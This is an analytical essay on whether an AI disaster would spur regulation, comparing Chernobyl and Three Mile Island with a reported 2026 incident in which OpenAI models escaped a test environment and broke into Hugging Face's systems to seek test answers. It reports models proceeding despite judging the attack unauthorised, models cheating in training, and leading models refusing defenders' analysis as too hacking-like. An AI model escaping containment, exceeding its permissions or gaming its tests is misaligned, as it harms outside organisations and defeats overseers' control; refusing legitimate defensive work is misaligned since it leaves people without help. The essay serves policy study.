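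*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared the yearly growth in operating reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl to estimate the accident's wider effect. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on the statistical controls. The drop in democracies was 0.7 to 1.2. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traced the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

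The economists argue that rival industries took advantage of the fear. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes after Chernobyl, but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but showed no similar interest in other public safety issues. Besides a culprit to blame, a well-funded competitor that wants the public to remember an accident may therefore help bring regulation. It isn't obvious which industry would play that role against AI.

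How much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused is unclear. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from the study that Chernobyl ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States and that Three Mile Island had very little effect. But the study counts reactors in operation, and a reactor can take a decade or more to build, so the plants that opened in the early 1980s had been decided on before Three Mile Island. American utilities placed their last order eight years before Chernobyl, so the number of operating reactors in the country would have stopped growing around 1990 even without that accident. CNAS, by contrast, cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, though that figure may partly reflect the collapse in orders that came before the accident.

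Chernobyl more plausibly discouraged construction in countries that still planned to build reactors, but even there it was not the only cause. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of the factors that made nuclear power hard to sell.

The slowdown also had victims. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants, and that the extra air pollution from burning fossil fuels instead led to the loss of 318 million years of life. They warn readers not to take the figure literally. It depends on how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused, which is in doubt. Marginal Revolution considers the pollution estimates rather high, but agrees that losing the plants killed many more people than the accident did. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, put global carbon emissions 6% higher than they would have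 been without the slowdown, IET reported.

### Whether strong regulation made reactors safer

The larger risk was a worse meltdown. Building fewer reactors leaves fewer that could melt down. But Makarin and colleagues found that democracies then kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents. They could not quantify the meltdowns avoided, so their work doesn't show whether the slowdown in construction made nuclear power safer overall.

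Kemeny's commission didn't think more rules would solve the problem. It concluded that the NRC's rules were already so long and complicated that they could make plants less safe, because everyone involved had come to equate following the rules with being safe. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail but neglected small faults, which happen more often and which operators have to control.

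During an earlier accident, operators had shut off the emergency cooling in much the same way, without serious consequences. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system warned his colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could cause a disaster elsewhere, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. Nobody had sent them when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down 13 months later.

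The regulator, the NRC, was no more alert. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found it too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety priority. Once the NRC called a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could license those plants without solving the problem. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, similarly reported that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and thought most of them unimportant. So institutions that had ignored a near miss seen only by engineers reacted once an accident became public. This supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about warnings, but it also shows how much publicity can change institutions' response.

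The official reforms were disappointing. The NRC's own inquiry warned that without basic changes "it could happen again", a line Devanney quotes in *TMI Lessons*. The government reorganised the agency, but later internal reviews suggested it often failed to inspect plants at all and that its staff lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing.

The industry did better by policing itself. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares the lessons from their mistakes. The utilities had good reason to take it seriously, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants, and its staff understood reactors better than government inspectors did. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90% in 2002. Output measures reliability more than safety, and deregulation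 of the electricity market accounts for some of the increase, but a plant has to be well run to operate at 90%.

AI companies might copy this after a disaster, and they would know the technology better than any regulator. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so sharing what they knew didn't put them at a competitive disadvantage. An AI company that slows down to fix a problem, or explains the fix to its rivals, may lose customers to them.

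The response to the September 11, 2001 attacks shows the same gap between strength and effectiveness on a larger scale. Optimists cite the response as forceful, while Bensinger lists the attacks beside COVID-19 as a disaster that the world did not handle sanely. Much of the response, including the invasion of Iraq, had little to do with preventing another such attack.

### Bensinger's case that a warning shot could do harm

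Bensinger expects badly aimed rules, and he also fears that a shock would worsen people's judgment. He thinks they need years to understand the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that a disaster would frighten them without improving their understanding. Frightened people in a hurry make worse decisions, and the rules they adopt may outlast the panic. AI researchers who resent the rules could turn against safety work altogether. Governments might also see how powerful AI is and decide to build more of it, much as they decided to build the atomic bomb after physicists warned them about it.

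He put rough numbers on this by imagining that AGI was due in 2050, with a 1% chance of turning out well, and asking what a warning shot in 2023 would do. He gave an 85% chance that it would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation a lot worse, and a 3% chance that it would make it a lot better. By these estimates, if it had a major effect, it would do harm four times out of five. He called the numbers very unreliable. He reasoned that success requires many things to go right together, so a random change is more likely to break something than to fix it.

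The figures are less discouraging than they look, because a 1% chance of success leaves little to lose. Even if "a lot worse" meant certain failure, a 12% chance of it would lower the chance of success by 0.12 percentage points on average. A 3% chance of raising the odds from 1% to 5% would offset that exactly, so any larger improvement would make the warning shot beneficial on balance. Bensinger might reply that he expects only modest improvements, and in his optimistic scenario a disaster delays AGI by about five years.

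By his own estimates, a longer delay would help a lot. In a more hopeful scenario, where AGI arrives in 2050 with a 10% chance of success, he guessed that ten more years would double the chance to 20%. A stall like the one in American nuclear power would easily provide those ten years. But utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, so the accident is weak evidence that a disaster could stall a growing industry that way. The response to Chernobyl also seems far from random, since the conventions and reactor upgrades dealt with faults that the accident had exposed.

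### The same accidents as a threat and as a hope

People with opposite aims use the nuclear analogy. CNAS presents the decline of nuclear power as a loss that the United States should avoid repeating. It warned in March 2025 that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the country behind its competitors. On this view, much of the harm from an accident comes from the backlash. CNAS objected to reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute, arguing that cutting safety work would endanger progress too, but it also opposed "heavy-handed regulations" based on speculative fears.

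Some people inside the AI industry hope for a regulatory backlash. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety. He said that leading chief executives admit the risk to humanity is enormous and privately wish they could stop. One had told him that the likely scenarios were so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In November 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI.

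An executive who wants to stop but can't stop alone is in the trap that Yudkowsky describes. A disaster might release every company from it at once, but only if governments knew which rules to write while they were frightened enough to act. After Chernobyl, governments had an international agency nearly thirty years old and a reactor whose faults engineers could identify and repair.

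## What an AI incident would need to prompt action, and what happened in 2026

Chernobyl led to new rules partly because everyone knew that a reactor had exploded, and many people then wanted fewer reactors. An AI disaster might not be so clear. In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to work on the most capable AI systems drew up eight conditions that an event would have to meet to prompt an effective response.

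| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger disaster |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The harm comes too quickly for people to get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
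| Backlash | People turn against further AI development, instead of wanting more AI for protection |
| Ready policy | Well-placed advocates already have a workable response to propose |

The researchers don't consider every condition essential. They think society could still wake up to the danger after a gradual series of harms, though with much more difficulty. They leave out the last condition when they grade possible disasters, because it depends mostly on how well advocates have prepared. Three Mile Island met most of the other conditions. It was sudden, nuclear scientists had called a meltdown impossible, and nobody doubted that a reactor was the cause.

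### An AI-caused pandemic

If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed millions of people, the pandemic could still be a poor warning about AI. Such a pandemic often comes to mind as a warning shot, probably because it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected.

One difficulty would be proving that AI contributed to an outbreak. Scientists still haven't settled where the 1918 influenza or COVID-19 began. To implicate AI, they would have to establish that a person made the pathogen and that AI gave important help, and the pathogen might carry no sign of either. The AI company could search its records, but it may have kept only the conversations its safety filters flagged, and a filter that failed to stop a request may also have failed to flag it. The company might also prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models, or use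 a model that nobody monitors.

Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, the public might want more AI. It would probably help doctors fight the disease, and governments would have a good reason to buy AI systems that detect suspicious orders of synthetic DNA. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

A cyberattack is easier to trace to AI, but many cyberattacks make little impression. In 2015 an attack on Ukraine's electricity grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. People seem to respond to disruption they can see. Cyberattacks are also so common that another might surprise nobody, and AI companies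 can argue that defenders need AI too.

### How the odds multiply

If the eight conditions were independent, an event with an 80% chance of meeting each one would have about a 17% chance of meeting them all. The true chance would be higher because meeting some conditions makes meeting others more likely. A shocking event, for example, is more likely to cause a backlash.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar calculation in 2022, in the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. He assumed that AI would end in disaster if there were no warning shots, and estimated the chance that warning shots would lead to a flourishing future instead. He multiplied four rough guesses:

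- a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens;
- a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for responding to it;
- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out;
- a 5% chance that the plan then makes the difference between disaster and a flourishing future.

The product is about 0.66%, or one in 150. The last guess, a 5% chance that the plan would succeed, lowers the product more than the other three combined, which multiply to 13%. Lifland chose 5% because he thinks AI risk is hard to reduce by any means. So his product is low mostly because he doubts that a good response would be enough, and only partly because he doubts that anyone would respond. He also considered 0.66% fairly high for something that might make a difference to AI risk.

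Lifland had come to think that a warning shot doesn't need to resemble the danger that most worries safety researchers. If people are frightened of AI and advocates have a plan ready, almost any frightening event might be enough to prompt action. This is a plausible account of how a policy could get adopted, but it makes the quality of the plan matter even more, because the event may draw attention to the wrong problem.

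### The argument that companies would respond

Soares had argued that governments would learn as little from a warning about AI as they had from the pandemic. Rohin Shah and another AI safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, replied that they had never relied mainly on governments. Hubinger hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already took the risk somewhat seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to show clearly that the risk was real, so that more people would work on alignment and companies would be more willing to use the resulting techniques.

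Thomas Larsen, another commenter, put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one did happen, he thought there was an 80% chance that society would move resources into alignment and become more cautious about making AI more capable. He expected most of this change to come from AI researchers, whom he considered easier to persuade than governments, and he predicted that OpenAI would shift most of its resources to alignment. If society did respond this way, he gave a 70% chance that it would be enough, though he was very unsure of that figure.

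Given a warning shot, Larsen's figures imply a 56% chance of success, while Lifland's imply less than 1%. Part of the gap arises because Lifland counted only cases where the warning shot made the difference, whereas Larsen also included cases where things would have gone well anyway. Larsen was also far more hopeful that extra work would solve the problem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against Larsen's prediction about OpenAI. He also rejected Larsen's estimate that the company already had about 30 alignment researchers, saying he didn't know of 30 people there who were trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Four years later, OpenAI had an incident that tested the prediction.

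### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible.

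The known damage was small. The models accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models (Scientific American, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). But OpenAI later notified dozens of other organisations that its models might have affected their services, and the targets included Australian government servers (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*).

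OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May. According to a New York Times report relayed by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had also warned executives that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees' warning was much like the engineer's memo that went unheeded for 13 months before Three Mile Island. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

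### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had used the same words a month earlier. Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the UK's AI Security Institute, had too, in an interview for Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). It is striking that the company at fault accepted the label, though Gwern would object that accepting it commits nobody to anything.

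Others thought the label flattered OpenAI. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argued that breaking into systems was the models' task in the test, and that the real problem was the company's sloppiness. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", and that OpenAI had described its failure in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She worried that this would lead Congress to regulate the wrong thing. She proposed mandatory incident reporting, independent audits, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for testing inside companies.

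OpenAI's investigation partly supports both views. The company was careless not to run its usual monitoring on these tests, and it said its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the models found security flaws that nobody had known about. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with Newport's account. Whichever account is right, a company that can't contain its present models will probably have more trouble with better ones.

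Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* disputes the claim, made by some people on social media, that the incident was marketing. It argues that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that the police were involved, which would make little sense as a way to sell software. A more serious argument is that the small amount of harm was reassuring, a view Scott Alexander attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Alexander replied that a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough shouldn't conclude that cancer is mild. The first case shows that the danger exists, but we need other evidence to judge how bad it could get.

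Several commentators made nuclear comparisons. Some security experts had long said that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make politicians act, and Kahn and Forlini asked whether this was it. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear plants, told Booth that technology companies had a very different idea of what counts as safe. Hinton's warning in November suggests he didn't think the AI Chernobyl had happened yet.

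The incident was a weak warning shot by the eight conditions. It was real but hardly visceral for anyone outside the industry, since the victim was another AI company and nobody got hurt. Safety researchers had predicted something like it for years. It was attributed only because OpenAI came forward. Laws in California and New York require AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could legally have kept quiet. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

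The backlash was mixed too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, seemed more impressed than angry. His staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but these refused because the work looked too much like hacking, so the staff used a Chinese open model, which anybody can download and run. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open defensive tools, which Platformer considers mostly a lobbying effort. As one would expect from the list of conditions, part of the industry responded to an AI attack by asking for more AI.

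### What the companies did

OpenAI's response gives Hubinger and Shah some support. The company says it paused a major kind of training on the models it planned to release, kept its largest planned run of that training on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as the better known of the two models involved in the incident. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI links these measures to the incident, and some of them also to the abilities of its next models.

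The measures are fairly well aimed. OpenAI published a long account of what caused the bad behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies train such behaviour away without finding the cause. OpenAI found, for instance, that models had learned to cheat in training and hardly ever gave up on impossible tasks. It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate separately.

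Still, this was less than Larsen predicted. OpenAI moved some staff and accepted delays, but it didn't say it had shifted most of its resources to alignment, and by late August some of the paused work was resuming. Nothing in the announcement stops the company from reversing its new rules. Before the incident, it had a policy of halting development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger without adequate safeguards. When Platformer asked whether this model had reached that level, OpenAI didn't answer.

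Soon after the incident, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it. Alexander discusses the letter alongside the incident, but its request doesn't mention Hugging Face, so the incident may not have prompted it. The letter isn't binding, and Soares called it too little, too late. Its main value may be in showing each company that the others would slow down too, since a company that stopped alone could fall behind.

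### What governments did

Some of the most forceful federal action came before the incident. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials with its skill at finding weaknesses in software. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test models 30 days before release, while stating that this created no mandatory licence. The same week, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after the company had strengthened its safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but could do so together with Mythos, which came shortly before it.

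American politicians responded to the incident. Representative Greg Casar called it "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Klonick wants something similar, though she rejects talk of rogue machines. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick presents the bill as an attempt to use the opportunity the incident created. Its sponsors had almost certainly drafted most of it beforehand, so a policy was ready, but it has no force unless Congress passes it.

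The states had more immediate powers. According to Gravestein's *The Great Misalignment* (2026), fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its evidence about the attack, which they thought showed that the company was unable or unwilling to keep its products safe. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). These steps might punish OpenAI and make other companies more careful for fear of punishment, but they don't set a standard for testing dangerous models.

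### Public opinion before and after

Americans were already worried about AI before July. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), from June, reported that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, another survey from before the incident, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

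The polls afterwards look similar. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is safer. In late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed since March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the poll's margin of error was 3 points. Support for building nuclear plants fell by about 15 points after Three Mile Island, and nothing in these polls suggests a shift that large.

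Concern may also be dividing along political lines, as Wei Dai predicted in 2020. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But support for safety rules is much broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

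Few voters treated AI as an urgent issue, at least before the incident. In a poll from around the start of June, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Whether past disasters are the right comparison

One objection, also from 2026, is that Chernobyl and September 11 are the wrong reference class. Politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives weren't clearly at risk. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and there might be no smaller incident first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power, and wouldn't need deaths to persuade them. On this view, nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because governments understood how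 destructive they would be before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete disarmament and disagreed only on the details.

The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since governments also hurried to build the bomb, and disagreement over details was enough to prevent disarmament. The objection also depends on people acting once they believe their lives are at stake, but in Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity and still didn't rank it as a top issue. Politicians have more power to act than voters, so they might behave differently, but they also tend to work on what voters care about.

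A commenter replied that most people's beliefs are emotional, and that a vivid event changes them far more easily than history or abstract predictions do. The commenter thought the event could be fictional, and suggested detailed scenarios, films, or even a video game. The film *The China Syndrome* somewhat supports this, though a real meltdown soon followed it.
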